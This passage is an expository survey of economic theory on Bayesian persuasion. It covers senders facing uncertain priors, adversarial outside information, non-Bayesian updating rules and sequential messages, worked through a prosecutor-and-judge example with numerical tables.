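A prosecutor with only one case to try can't experiment, but he may have data. In the main example of *Data-Driven Persuasion*, he knows only that the court convicts 40% of defendants. If every earlier prosecutor wanted as many convictions as possible, half of the convicted and none of the acquitted were guilty, so the rate of guilt is 20%. If they all wanted as many acquittals as possible, all of the convicted and half of the acquitted were guilty, so the rate is 70%. To be safe, he plans for 20% and sends the incriminating message about every guilty defendant and a quarter of the innocent. This guarantees a conviction rate of at least 40%, and the rate rises to 47.5% if 30% of defendants are guilty. With two actions and more than two states, there is no single worst prior to plan for, and no policy is guaranteed to do as well as the unknown policies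 that produced the data.

In *Persuasion with unknown beliefs*, Kosterina (2022) studies a sender who is confident of his own prior but unsure of the receiver's. He knows only that she gives each state at least 1 − *a* times its probability under a reference prior, where *a* measures his ignorance. He maximises his worst-case payoff across the priors that meet this condition.

With two states, the worst prior is again the lowest. If the reference prior is 0.3 and *a* is 0.1, the judge may put the probability of guilt as low as 0.27. The prosecutor then sends the incriminating message for about 37% of innocent defendants instead of 43%, and the judge convicts 55.9% of all defendants instead of 60%. If her prior is in fact 0.3, she is right about 74% of the time instead of 70%, so she benefits from the prosecutor's caution.

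With more states, the worst prior depends on the policy. Suppose the state is a number *w*, and the receiver acts if she expects it to be at least *w*\*. The sender always wants her to act. Kosterina's main theorem states that he needs only two messages, one of which recommends action. He always sends it in states above *w*\*. Below *w*\* he sends it with probability

*c* / (*w*\* − *w*), or 1 if this is larger,

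in some states and never in the others. The constant *c* is the same for all states, so the graph of this probability is a hyperbola. He includes a state if he thinks it likely himself, if it is close to *w*\*, and if he knows little about how likely the receiver thinks it is.

One of Kosterina's examples shows where the hyperbola comes from. The states are 0, 1 and 2, and *w*\* is 1.6. Suppose the receiver gives state 2 a probability of 1/2, but the sender doesn't know how she divides the rest between 0 and 1. If she puts it all on state *w*, and he recommends action in that state with probability π(*w*), she will follow the recommendation only if

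π(*w*) × (1.6 − *w*) ≤ 2 − 1.6.

The receiver might put the remaining weight on either state, so the condition must hold in both cases. It allows the sender to recommend action with probability 2/3 in state 1 and 1/4 in state 0. If he knew that she split the remaining weight equally, and he considered the two states equally likely, he would always recommend action in state 1 but would do so with probability only 1/8 in state 0.

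So ignorance leads the sender to spread his recommendations over more states and to make them less often in each. The receiver gains from fewer bad recommendations in the states he already included, but loses from bad recommendations in the new ones, which may be the worst states for her. Kosterina proves that more ignorance helps her if he already recommends action with positive probability in every state, but that otherwise it can hurt them both. As his ignorance becomes complete, he recommends action only in states where she would want it herself, which is as good for her as full disclosure. Kosterina suggests that courts might therefore wait before telling prosecutors which judge will hear a case.

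### When the sender does not know what else she will learn

Outside information is more dangerous to the sender than an unknown prior, because it may arrive after his message and depend on it. Dworczak and Pavan (2022), in *Preparing for the Worst But Hoping for the Best*, imagine an opponent, Nature, who sees the sender's message and then tells the receiver whatever hurts the sender most. The sender first keeps only the policies with the highest guaranteed payoff against Nature. Among these, he picks the one that does best if his own view of the situation is right, for instance that the receiver has no other source. Dworczak and Pavan call the result a robust solution.

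The textbook policy does not guarantee any conviction rate above zero. Suppose a witness hears the incriminating message, which raises the judge's belief to 0.5, and then proves guilt in one in a hundred guilty cases. Otherwise, the lack of proof lowers the judge's belief to about 0.497, and she acquits. The conviction rate falls from 60% to 0.3%, and the witness can bring it arbitrarily close to zero by proving guilt less often. Full disclosure guarantees 30%, because the witness has nothing to add. No policy can guarantee more, since the witness could always reveal the whole truth.

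Their main result, the separation theorem, identifies which states the sender must never leave the receiver unsure between. Let *V*(μ) be his payoff at belief μ if the receiver breaks ties against him, and *V*ᶠᵘˡˡ(μ) his average payoff if someone then reveals the state. He can safely leave her unsure about a set of states only if

*V*(μ) ≥ *V*ᶠᵘˡˡ(μ)

for every belief μ on that set. If the condition fails at even one belief, Nature can sometimes bring her to that belief and reveal the state the rest of the time, which leaves him worse off than if he had disclosed everything. A robust solution is a policy that pays most, on the sender's own view, among those that never mix such states.

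Guilt and innocence fail the condition, because a judge who thinks guilt unlikely but possible never convicts, whereas revealing the truth would bring some convictions. Dworczak and Pavan conclude that full disclosure is the only robust solution for the standard prosecutor. The same is true for a prosecutor who suspects that the judge has a private test but has no idea how accurate it is. Full disclosure gets him a conviction in 30% of cases, but he could raise that to 43.3% if he knew that the test was right 80% of the time.

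With more than two states, the sender may still be able to hide something. In Dworczak and Pavan's own example, half of all defendants are innocent, a quarter have committed a misdemeanour and a quarter a felony. The judge convicts if guilt has a probability of at least 2/3. She gives the maximum sentence if a felony is at least as likely as a misdemeanour, and a shorter one otherwise. The prosecutor wants long sentences. Suppose the minimum is 2 years and the maximum 10. The average sentence, counting acquittals as zero, is:

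| Policy | If the judge has no other source | In the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook policy | 7.5 years | 0 |
| Reveal only whether the defendant is guilty | 5 years | 3 years |
| Full disclosure | 3 years | 3 years |

The robust solution is to reveal only whether the defendant is guilty. The worst a witness can then do is reveal which crime the defendant committed, and that leaves the prosecutor no worse off than if he had revealed it himself. He has to separate the innocent from the guilty, but separating the two crimes gains him nothing in the worst case.

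A sender who fears outside information has a reason to disclose more, but not always everything. Dworczak and Pavan prove that for any policy that is best in the standard model, some robust solution is either at least as informative or impossible to rank against it, because each reveals something the other hides. This result depends on Nature seeing the sender's message before choosing what else the receiver learns, and it can fail if Nature and the sender choose at the same time.

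This applies only if the sender is also deeply unsure about the receiver's sources. Dworczak and Pavan cite Hu and Weng (2021), who found that the standard solution still works when the sender is only slightly unsure of what the receiver knows. The sender need not care about the worst case above everything else, however. Dworczak and Pavan show that, under mild conditions, he chooses the same policies if he maximises a weighted average of his payoffs in the expected and worst cases and gives the worst case enough weight.

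## A judge who misapplies Bayes' rule

The judge with a private test reasons correctly about evidence that the prosecutor can't see. Another judge might have no private source and know both the prior and the prosecutor's policy, but misapply Bayes' rule. De Clippel and Zhang (2022), in *Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, work out what a sender can achieve against such a receiver if he knows her mistake and makes none himself. The working paper, de Clippel and Zhang (2020), already contained most of the theory and cites several studies in which real judges made errors of this kind, including neglect of base rates.

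### When a distortion function exists

As in the fibre case, a distortion function *D* maps the correct posterior ν to the receiver's belief *D*(ν) in the same way under every sender policy, though *D* can depend on the prior. De Clippel and Zhang prove that an updating rule has such a function if and only if the receiver's belief after a message depends only on that message's likelihood ratios.

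Suppose the standard prosecutor puts half of his incriminating reports, chosen at random, in red folders and the rest in blue ones. For guilty and innocent defendants alike, a red folder is half as likely as an incriminating report, so the likelihood ratio is still 7/3. A judge with a distortion function must therefore hold the same belief after a folder of either colour as after a plain report, however many other messages the prosecutor might have sent.

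The test works because, for a given prior, the likelihood ratios and the correct posterior determine each other. Any rule that uses only the ratios is therefore a function of the correct posterior.

One rule that fails the test is to learn nothing unless the policy reveals the state in every case. Suppose one message proves guilt. If the prosecutor's only other message proves innocence, a judge who follows this rule raises her belief in guilt from 0.3 to 1 after the first message. If the other message leaves some doubt, she ignores both messages and her belief stays at 0.3. The correct posterior after the first message is 1 in both cases, so her belief is not a function of the correct posterior. The prosecutor can persuade her only by full disclosure, which leads to conviction 30% of the time.

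Correlation neglect also fails the test. *D* describes only the response to a single message. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that different series of messages can lead to the same correct posterior but leave the receiver with different beliefs.

### Why concavification still works

The sender still chooses among correct posteriors, and these still average to the prior. The receiver's mistake changes only what she does after each of them. If *v̂*(*b*) is his payoff when she holds belief *b*, then his payoff as a function of the correct posterior is

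*v̌*(ν) = *v̂*(*D*(ν)),

and the most he can get is the height of the concavification of *v̌* at the prior. If his payoff also depends on the state, he uses ν to average over the states, while her action depends on *D*(ν). As in the standard model, he never needs more messages than there are states.

If *D* is increasing, the prosecutor's *v̌* is still a step function, but the step is now at the posterior ν\* where *D*(ν\*) = 0.5. His best policy has the same form as before, with ν\* in place of 0.5, so the conviction rate is 0.3/ν\* if ν\* lies between 0.3 and 1.

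### What each mistake does to the conviction rate

A conservative judge moves only part of the way from the prior to the correct posterior:

*D*(ν) = χμ₀ + (1 − χ)ν,

where χ is the weight on the prior. With χ = 0.1, her belief reaches 0.5 when 0.03 + 0.9ν = 0.5, so ν\* is about 0.522 and the conviction rate is 57.4%. As χ rises, the prosecutor has to leave out more and more innocent defendants. At χ = 5/7, only proof of guilt will do, because 5/7 × 0.3 + 2/7 × 1 = 0.5. He then discloses everything and convicts 30%. Above 5/7, even proof leaves her below 0.5, and she acquits everyone. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, give the general limit. A receiver who acts at a belief of *q* or more is beyond persuasion if χ exceeds (1 − *q*) / (1 − μ₀).

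The most common formula for non-Bayesian updating comes from Grether (1980). After message *m*, the receiver's belief in state ω is proportional to

π(*m* | ω)^β × μ₀(ω)^α.

Bayes' rule sets both exponents to 1. If α is below 1, the receiver neglects base rates. She underweights the evidence if β is below 1 and overweights it if β is above 1. Her distortion function *D*(ν) is proportional to ν(ω)^β × μ₀(ω)^(α−β).

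With this rule, the standard judge convicts if *L*^β × (3/7)^α is at least 1, where *L* is the likelihood ratio of the message. The prosecutor can therefore include a share (3/7)^(α/β) of innocent defendants, and the conviction rate is

0.3 + 0.7 × (3/7)^(α/β).

The judge convicts 75.8% of defendants when α = 0.5 and β = 1, and 42.9% when α = 1 and β = 0.5. Only the ratio of the exponents matters, because the judge convicts at even odds. A judge who gives both the prior and the evidence half their proper weight (α = β = 0.5) therefore convicts 60% of defendants, the same share as a Bayesian.

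A receiver may also apply Bayes' rule correctly but start from a prior μ₀ᴿ that differs from the sender's. Alonso and Câmara (2016) were the first to study persuasion in this case. *D*(ν) is then proportional to

ν(ω) × μ₀ᴿ(ω) / μ₀(ω).

If the true rate of guilt is 0.3 but the judge believes it is 0.2, the prosecutor can get a quarter of innocent defendants convicted, which brings the overall conviction rate to 47.5%. If she believes it is 0.4, he can get two thirds of them convicted, and the overall rate rises to 76.7%. Base-rate neglect with β = 1 also amounts to starting from the wrong prior. With α = 0.5, for example, the judge acts as if her prior were 0.396 and updates correctly from there.

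For every hundred defendants, the best policy against each judge gives these results:

| Judge | Correct posterior needed | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.5 | 60 | 30 | 70 |
| Conservative, χ = 0.1 | 0.522 | 57.4 | 27.4 | 72.6 |
| Conservative, χ = 0.5 | 0.7 | 42.9 | 12.9 | 87.1 |
| Conservative, χ = 5/7 | 1 | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Conservative, χ above 5/7 | none is enough | 0 | 0 | 70 |
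| Base-rate neglect, α = 0.5 | 0.396 | 75.8 | 45.8 | 54.2 |
| Too little weight on evidence, β = 0.5 | 0.7 | 42.9 | 12.9 | 87.1 |
| Prior of 0.2 | 0.632 | 47.5 | 17.5 | 82.5 |

If the prosecutor can get any convictions, every guilty defendant is convicted, so the judge's only errors are wrongful convictions. A judge who is harder to convince is therefore more accurate, as long as she can still be convinced.

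The judge who neglects base rates would do better to acquit everyone. By contrast, Pan and colleagues state that persuasion never leaves a conservative receiver worse off than no persuasion. A conservative judge's belief lies between the prior and the correct posterior, so if the prior favours acquittal but her belief favours conviction, the correct posterior must favour conviction even more strongly.

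Base-rate neglect also lets an empty message, one that is equally probable in both states, raise the judge's belief from 0.3 to 0.396, when it should leave it unchanged. If she needed a belief of only 0.39 to convict, she would convict everyone after an empty message, though she would acquit everyone if the prosecutor said nothing. Because an empty message may already be persuasive, De Clippel and Zhang measure the sender's gain against what he would get by staying silent.

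### When recommending a verdict is not enough

A prosecutor facing a Bayesian judge with two possible verdicts never needs more than two messages. If the prosecutor merges all the messages that lead the judge to convict, her posterior after the merged message is an average of her posteriors after the original messages, so she still convicts. This is a form of the revelation principle, under which the sender can simply recommend an action. De Clippel and Zhang show that the principle can fail for other updating rules when there are three or more states.

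Suppose the defendant, his neighbour and his brother are equally likely to have committed a crime. Convicting the defendant is worth 1.2 to the judge if he did it and −1 if one of the others did. Acquitting him is worth 0. The judge follows Grether's rule with α = 1 and β = 0.5, so her belief in each suspect's guilt is proportional to the square root of the message's probability if that suspect did it.

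The prosecutor does best with two incriminating messages. The first rules out the brother, and the prosecutor sends it whenever the neighbour did it and in 69.4% of the cases where the defendant did. Since 1.2 × √0.694 = 1, the judge is just willing to convict. The second rules out the neighbour, and the prosecutor sends it in the other 30.6% of the cases where the defendant did it and in 44% of the cases where the brother did. The judge convicts again because 1.2 × √0.306 and √0.44 are both about 0.663. Overall, she convicts the defendant 81.3% of the time.

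If the prosecutor merged the incriminating messages into a single recommendation to convict, the judge would weigh 1.2 against 1 + 0.663 and acquit. With only one incriminating message, the prosecutor can get a conviction at most 68% of the time. The square root inflates small probabilities but leaves zero at zero, so he gains by completely ruling out one of the other suspects in each message.

With three or more states and a one-to-one distortion function *D*, recommendations are enough in every problem if and only if *D* maps straight lines to straight lines. Conservative updating has this property (unless χ is 1), and so does Bayesian updating from a different prior. Grether's rule has it only if β = 1. With two states, an increasing *D* is enough.

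The best policy is quite different if the judge makes too much of the evidence. With β = 2, the prosecutor should send a single incriminating message whenever the defendant did it and in 77.5% of the cases where each of the others did. Squaring makes a probability of 0.775 count as only 0.6, so the prosecutor gains by leaving both alternatives open. The judge then convicts the defendant 85% of the time. Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Inertial Updating*, generalize Grether's rule by replacing the two powers with any increasing functions. They find that the form of the best policy depends critically on the curvature of the function applied to the likelihoods, while the distortion of the prior makes no qualitative difference.

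### Which receiver a sender would choose

A Bayesian judge would convict the defendant in 73.3% of these cases. A judge with β = 0.5 is therefore easier to exploit than a Bayesian here, although she was harder to exploit in the standard example.

De Clippel and Zhang prove that such reversals occur for any two distinct updating rules with one-to-one distortion functions. With the states and the prior held fixed, the sender does strictly better against a judge who uses the first rule in some problems, and strictly better against one who uses the second in others. Bayes' rule is one of these rules, so no mistake of this kind always helps the sender or always hurts him.

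The proof starts with a correct posterior ν at which the two rules lead to different beliefs. It uses a receiver who takes the sender's favourite action only if her belief is exactly *D*(ν), the belief the first rule produces at ν. Under the second rule, she reaches that belief only from some other correct posterior, or never. Since the two posteriors differ, some sender payoffs make this action good for him on average at the first posterior and bad at the second. With these payoffs, he gains from persuasion only if she uses the first rule. Swapping the two rules gives a problem in which he gains only if she uses the second.

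The proof relies on a sender who cares about the state. If he cares only about the receiver's action, as the prosecutor does, he always does at least as well against a less conservative receiver, because he can produce more sets of beliefs in her.

De Clippel and Zhang also give an example in which a sender would rather face a conservative receiver than a Bayesian one. A manager is considering a new venture, which is equally likely to be good or bad, and could put either Abe or Bob in charge. Abe gets 1 from running a good venture, −2 from running a bad one and 0 if he is not chosen. When Abe is in charge, the manager's interests match his. Bob would make both the gains and the losses larger, so she prefers him once she puts the probability that the venture is good above 4/5. Abe is the sender and designs the study she will see.

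If he reveals everything, the manager chooses either Bob or nobody. Against a Bayesian manager, his best study gives her a posterior of 4/5 with probability 5/8 and 0 otherwise. His expected payoff is

5/8 × (4/5 − 2 × 1/5) = 1/4.

If the manager is conservative with χ = 0.1, he can raise the correct posterior to 5/6, because her belief is then 0.05 + 0.9 × 5/6 = 4/5. This happens with probability 3/5, and his payoff is

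3/5 × (5/6 − 2 × 1/6) = 3/10.

Abe never wanted to run a bad venture. He hid information only to keep the manager from becoming confident enough to choose Bob, and her caution means he can hide less. With χ = 0.4, he could tell her everything, still get the job whenever the venture was good, and earn 1/2. The manager also gains from her mistake, because their interests match whenever she picks him.

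### A consumer with a bias against the product

A firm designs the information that a consumer sees about how well its product suits her. De Clippel and Zhang assume that her belief is a mixture of the correct posterior, with weight 1 − χ, and some fixed belief ν\*, with weight χ. Conservative updating is the case in which ν\* is the prior. They show that the firm should treat her as a Bayesian with a different outside option. If the outside option is worth *u* and the fixed belief puts the product's average quality at *e*, the firm has to convince her that the quality is at least

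(*u* − χ*e*) / (1 − χ).

Suppose the quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and *u* is 0.6. The firm does best to reveal only whether the quality is above some cutoff. For a Bayesian consumer, the cutoff is 0.2, because the average quality above it is 0.6. She buys 80% of the time and gets 0.6 on average, the same as if she had never heard of the product.

A consumer who puts a weight of 1/4 on the belief that the product is worthless will buy only if the correct average quality is at least 0.8. The firm therefore has to raise the cutoff to 0.6, the quality at which buying becomes a good idea. She buys 40% of the time and gets 0.68 on average, the same as if she knew the quality. If the weight is above 0.4, she never buys and gets 0.6 again. A bias in favour of the product only hurts her. With a weight of 0.2 on the belief that the product is perfect, she buys after an empty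 message, whatever the quality, and gets 0.5 on average.

The bias against the product helps the consumer only if the firm knows about it. If the firm assumed she was Bayesian and used a cutoff of 0.2, her estimate of the quality after the good message would be 0.45, and she would never buy. Similarly, a conservative judge benefits from her bias only if the prosecutor knows her rule. If he uses the textbook policy, she acquits everyone and is right 70% of the time, however small her χ.

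### A prosecutor who is unsure of the rule

If the sender can assign a probability to each rule the receiver might use, he can average the functions *v̌* over the rules and concavify the result. Suppose each judge is either Bayesian or conservative with χ = 0.1. Under the textbook policy, Bayesian judges convict 60% of defendants and conservative judges convict none. Under a policy aimed at a posterior of 0.522, both types convict 57.4%. The prosecutor should use the textbook policy only if he is more than 95.7% sure that the judge is Bayesian.

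The prosecutor may instead want a guaranteed conviction rate. De Clippel and Zhang consider a sender who knows only that the receiver's belief lies within ε of the correct posterior. At each posterior, the sender assumes the belief in this range that is worst for him, then concavifies the resulting payoff. In the standard example, the prosecutor aims for a posterior of 0.5 + ε. If ε is 0.05, his conviction rate is 54.5%, whatever error the judge makes within that range. A judge who makes no error is then right 75.5% of the time, so she benefits from his caution. The same method can accommodate doubts about her prior, which Kosterina studies, because each possible prior has its own distortion function.

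The receiver may also fail to act on her beliefs consistently. Tang and Ho (2021), in *On the Bayesian Rational Assumption in Information Design*, combine a distortion function with noisy choice. In their model, a judge who believes in guilt with probability *b* convicts with probability

e^(λ*b*) / (e^(λ*b*) + e^(λ(1−*b*))),

where a larger λ means less noise. The sender's payoff is then a smooth curve, and concavification still gives the best policy. Suppose the judge updates correctly but λ is 10, so that she convicts half the time at a belief of 0.5 and 88% of the time at 0.6. The textbook policy then convicts only 30%. The prosecutor does best to aim for a posterior of about 0.62, which convicts 44.4%.

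A sender who meets the same conservative receiver many times can learn her χ from her actions. Pan and colleagues base their method on the fact that aiming for too low a posterior hurts the sender far more than aiming for one that is too high. Against a judge with χ = 0.1, aiming for a posterior of 0.53 instead of 0.522 lowers the conviction rate by less than one percentage point, but aiming for 0.52 loses every conviction. The sender therefore starts with a very cautious policy and makes it less cautious in equal steps until the receiver refuses. He then returns to the last policy that worked and repeats the process with the step size squared. The steps shrink quickly, from 1/2 to 1/4, 1/16 and 1/256.

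His total loss is of order log log *T* over *T* rounds, and Pan and colleagues prove that no method has a better rate. If he instead kept halving the range of possible values, he would be too bold more often, and his guarantee would be only of order log *T*. Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, the two losses are about 3 and 14. If he doesn't know the prior either, log log *T* is still possible with two states and two actions. In general, the loss is at least of order log *T*, and nobody has yet found a method that achieves this rate.

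### An almost-Bayesian receiver

The prosecutor protects himself against the judge's errors by making his incriminating message more accurate, but in other problems a cautious sender reveals less. *Almost-Bayesian Quadratic Persuasion (Extended Version)* (Massicot and Langbort, 2024) studies a receiver who has to estimate an unknown quantity *x*. The sender assumes only that her estimate is within ε of the Bayesian one, and he plans for the worst case. In the paper's worked example, *x* is normally distributed around 0, possibly in several dimensions. The sender wants her estimate to be *kx*, and his loss is the squared distance between the two. If she is Bayesian, he reveals everything when *k* is above 1/2 and nothing when it is below.

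Take one dimension with a variance of 1, and let *k* be 0.75. The sender might be an adviser who wants a client to react to only three quarters of any news. Compared with sending an empty message, revealing *x* changes his expected cost in the worst case by

−0.5*x*² + 0.5ε|*x*|.

The first term is his gain from an estimate of *x* instead of 0, since *x* is closer to 0.75*x* than 0 is. The second term appears because her error may push the estimate further beyond 0.75*x*. He therefore gains from revealing *x* only if *x* is more than ε away from 0. If he reveals it in those cases and sends the same empty message in all others, he reveals *x* about 62% of the time when ε is 0.5 but only 13% of the time when ε is 1.5.

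When the receiver is Bayesian and *x* is normally distributed, the sender can always do his best with a linear policy, which reports a multiple of *x*, possibly with noise. Massicot and Langbort prove that this is not always true when the receiver is almost Bayesian. In the example, the best linear policy reveals everything until ε passes about 1.25, and nothing after that. In more general problems, even the best linear policy is hard to find, but their bounds show that linear policies are still close to optimal. They also find that the sender shares less as the receiver departs further from Bayes' rule, and that this hurts the receiver.

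A sender's caution helps the judge but hurts the client because the two senders would treat a Bayesian receiver differently. The prosecutor's best policy against a Bayesian gives the judge nothing of value, so any change can only help her. The adviser would tell a Bayesian client everything, so caution can only reduce what the client learns.

### Wrong arithmetic or a wrong model

The naive judge in the fibre case applied Bayes' rule to a wrong model, but to an observer she seemed to have a distortion function. Often, a judge who has a distortion function can also be described as a Bayesian with a wrong model. A conservative judge with χ = 0.1 has exactly the beliefs of a Bayesian who thinks that a clerk replaces one report in ten with a report from another case chosen at random. This Bayesian would also predict correctly how often each message arrives, because shuffling reports doesn't change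 how many there are of each kind. Bohren and Hauser list linear underreaction (another name for conservative updating) among the rules that are consistent with a wrong model and an accurate forecast of one's own beliefs.

Not every mistake has such an interpretation. For two states, Bohren and Hauser's condition is that the prior must lie strictly between the lowest and highest beliefs the receiver can end up with. Suppose a judge with α = 0.5 sees the result of a weak test, which is right 55% of the time. Her belief in guilt is 0.444 after a positive result and 0.349 after a negative one. Both are above her prior of 0.3, but a Bayesian's belief cannot rise after both results. To describe this judge as a Bayesian, we also have to give her a wrong prior, in this case 0.396.

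With stronger evidence, the same judge can pass the test. Under the prosecutor's best policy, her belief is either 0 or 0.5, and her prior of 0.3 lies between them. She could therefore be a Bayesian who wrongly thinks that the prosecutor sends the incriminating message about 43% of innocent defendants, rather than about 65%. As in the fibre case, only a forecast of how often the message arrives could distinguish the two judges. The Bayesian expects it in 60% of cases, but it arrives in 75.8%.

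When the model is wrong, some non-Bayesian rules lead to better learning than Bayes' rule, as Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) show in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*. The fibre case illustrates this in persuasion. If the naive judge also underweights evidence, with β = 0.5, she takes the square root of her likelihood ratio of 9 and acts on 3, which is close to the correct 2.6. The prosecutor can then add only 7.4% of the non-matches to his incriminating message, instead of a third. The conviction rate falls from 61.3% to 46.3%, and the share of cases the judge gets right rises from 58.3% to 69.3%.

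## A prosecutor who presents evidence in instalments

The judges above who misapplied Bayes' rule each received a single message. Real prosecutors present evidence over days or weeks, and a judge may revise her belief many times before reaching a verdict.

Splitting up the evidence is pointless if she is Bayesian. She multiplies the odds of guilt by the likelihood ratio of each message, so after two messages her odds are

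prior odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂.

She would reach the same odds if the prosecutor presented both messages together. This holds even if he chooses the second investigation after seeing the result of the first. He can do at once anything he can do in stages, so his limit is still 60%.

For other updating rules, we have to say what happens between messages. The usual assumption is that the judge applies her rule afresh each time, with her latest belief in place of the prior:

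*b*ₙ = *D*(*b*ₙ₋₁, νₙ).

Here νₙ is the belief that a Bayesian who started from *b*ₙ₋₁ would form after message *n*, and *D* is the judge's distortion function for that starting point. The prosecutor updates correctly, so he and the judge usually disagree after the first message. The judge gives her verdict only when he has finished.

### Two judges who respond to timing

Take two invented judges in the standard case, with a prior of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5. One is conservative and keeps a weight of 0.75 on her current belief. Proof of guilt takes her only to

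0.75 × 0.3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.475,

so no single message can make her convict. But if the prosecutor then proves guilt a second time, she moves to

0.75 × 0.475 + 0.25 × 1 ≈ 0.606,

and she convicts. The second proof would tell a Bayesian nothing, because she would already be certain. The conservative judge still has doubts, so she treats it as new evidence.

The prosecutor can do slightly better than prove guilt twice. To find his best pair of messages, we find the best second message for each belief that the first message might produce, then concavify the resulting payoffs. His first message should incriminate every guilty defendant and about 15% of the innocent ones, and his second should incriminate every guilty defendant and about 21% of the innocent ones still under suspicion. This convicts 32.2% of defendants.

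The other judge neglects base rates, following Grether's rule with an exponent of 0.5 on the prior and 1 on the evidence. As before, an empty first message raises her belief that the defendant is guilty from 0.3 to 0.396. If the prosecutor then sends a second message that incriminates every guilty defendant and 81% of the innocent, she convicts 86.6% of defendants, compared with 75.8% with one message.

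He gains nothing by putting evidence in the first message, because whatever she learns from it becomes part of her prior for the second, and she neglects her prior. An empty first message helps him because it makes her give less weight to her original reason for acquitting.

For every hundred defendants, the results are:

| Judge | Presentation | Convictions | Innocent people convicted | Correct decisions |
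|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | Any single message | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Conservative | Proof of guilt, twice | 30 | 0 | 100 |
| Conservative | Best two messages | 32.2 | 2.2 | 97.8 |
| Base-rate neglect | Best single message | 75.8 | 45.8 | 54.2 |
| Base-rate neglect | Best two messages | 86.6 | 56.6 | 43.4 |
| Base-rate neglect | Two empty messages, then one informative | 93 | 63 | 37 |

The prosecutor gains from instalments with both judges. The conservative judge gains too, but the other judge makes even more mistakes than before. With enough empty messages, the prosecutor can bring that judge's belief as close to 0.5 as he likes and get almost everyone convicted. Kobayashi points out that this happens whatever the original prior, regards such outcomes as unnatural in some settings, and suggests limiting the number of messages or using a different rule.

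### When several messages help

In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das identify four kinds of problem in which a sender gains from sending more than one message. They make two main assumptions about the receiver. Her beliefs stay interior, which means that she never rules out a state, even after proof of another. She also learns eventually, which means that her belief converges to a posterior if she keeps getting messages that would each lead a Bayesian to it. For some of the results, it is enough that repeated proof of a state convinces her. A conservative receiver meets both conditions. After *n* proofs of guilt, the judge above still gives innocence a probability of 0.7 × 0.75ⁿ.

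Grether's rule does not keep beliefs interior, because a single proof of guilt makes the judge certain. The results below therefore do not cover the judge who neglects base rates, although the prosecutor also gains from presenting evidence to that judge in instalments.

Their first result concerns problems like the prosecutor's, in which the receiver has two actions and the sender always wants the same one. The receiver would not take that action at the prior, but she would at some belief short of certainty. Under the two assumptions, the sender gains from several messages in every problem of this kind if and only if the receiver's rule is weakly Bayes-plausible. A rule is weakly Bayes-plausible if the prior is always some weighted average of the beliefs she might end up with, though the weights need not be the true probabilities.

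The condition ensures that a single message can't always secure a conviction. If every possible message did, the prior would be an average of beliefs at which the judge convicts, so she would convict without any evidence. Under the best single policy, she therefore acquits after at least one message. Since she has not ruled out guilt at that point, the prosecutor can try again.

In Azrieli and Das's example, the prior probability of guilt is 0.25 and the judge is conservative with χ = 0.5. Under the best single policy, she convicts a third of defendants and sees proof that the rest are innocent, but she still gives their guilt a probability of 0.125. Suppose the prosecutor then orders another test for them, which would incriminate any guilty defendant but only one innocent defendant in 49. An incriminating result raises her probability of guilt to 0.5, which is enough for her to convict,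 so the overall conviction rate rises from 33.3% to 34.7%.

The conviction rate also has an upper limit, however long the presentation lasts. When the defendant is innocent, a conservative judge's belief in guilt can't rise on average. From a prior of 0.3, it therefore reaches 0.5 for at most 60% of innocent defendants, so the conviction rate can't exceed 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 72%. The true maximum may be much lower. For the judge with a weight of 0.75, a very long series of very weak messages gives about 36%. Azrieli and Das say that the best sequence is hard to find even in simple problems, because a single concavification no longer gives the answer.

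The second result is about a receiver whose action equals her estimate of some quantity, and a sender who wants that estimate to be as high as possible. If she is Bayesian or conservative, a single message can't help him, because her estimates average out to her initial estimate. He gains from sending several messages if she is conservative and her rule is also "balanced", meaning that her errors after the different possible messages are not all in the same direction.

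Suppose the quantity is 0 or 1 with equal probability and χ is 0.5. The sender reveals it. If it is 0, the receiver's estimate falls to 0.25 and the sender stops. If it is 1, her estimate rises to 0.75, and a second proof raises it to 0.875. Her average estimate is then 0.5625 instead of 0.5, and it approaches 0.625 if the sender keeps repeating the proof whenever the quantity is 1.

The prosecutor can get slightly more, just above 0.635, by first sending a favourable message, always if the quantity is 1 and 41.5% of the time if it is 0. He then reveals the truth to those who received that message. The message has raised their belief, so those who learn that the quantity is 0 end at about 0.30 instead of 0.25. The average can never exceed 0.75.

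If the sender and the receiver want the same thing, the sender gains from sending several messages exactly when no single message achieves what full information would achieve with a Bayesian receiver. A prosecutor who wanted only correct verdicts would therefore have a reason to repeat his proof if the judge's χ was above 5/7, but not otherwise.

The last result uses preferences from Crawford and Sobel's model of communication. The receiver wants her action to match the state, the sender wants it to exceed the state by a fixed amount, and each loses the square of the distance between the action and their target. The sender always gains from several messages if the rule is balanced. If the receiver is conservative, his best single policy is to reveal everything. When the state is the highest possible, her action still falls short of it, so he gains by proving the state again.

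All these results assume that the sender makes no mistakes himself. The 2025 version of *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* also considers the case where the sender and receiver are both conservative, and proves that the sender's best expected payoff is then the same as if neither were.

### Rules under which timing never matters

Cripps (2019), in *Divisible Updating*, calls an updating rule divisible if a person ends with the same belief whether she updates once on all the evidence or several times on parts of it. If her rule isn't divisible, evidence that would cancel out under Bayes' rule can still change her belief. Suppose a judge has a prior of 0.5, is conservative with χ = 0.5, and sees two results from a test that is right 75% of the time. Her belief in guilt ends at 0.491 if the incriminating result comes before the exonerating one, and at 0.509 if it comes after. If she convicts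 whenever her belief is at least 0.5, she acquits in the first case and convicts in the second.

Cripps shows that divisible rules are close relatives of Bayes' rule. He adds three conditions: empty messages change nothing, the names of the messages don't matter, and from at least one starting point the right evidence can produce any belief short of certainty. A rule meets all four conditions if and only if it works in three steps:

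1. Translate the current belief into a "shadow" belief.
2. Update the shadow belief by Bayes' rule.
3. Translate the result back.

The translation must be one-to-one and always the same. The evidence enters only in the second step, where how the messages are grouped makes no difference. An earlier version, Cripps (2018), adds that if the person's beliefs must also average to her prior, Bayes' rule is the only updating rule left.

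Grether's rule shows what can go wrong. With exponent α on the prior and β on the evidence, two separate updates give odds of

(prior odds)^(α²) × *L*₁^(αβ) × *L*₂^β,

while a single update on both messages gives

(prior odds)^α × *L*₁^β × *L*₂^β.

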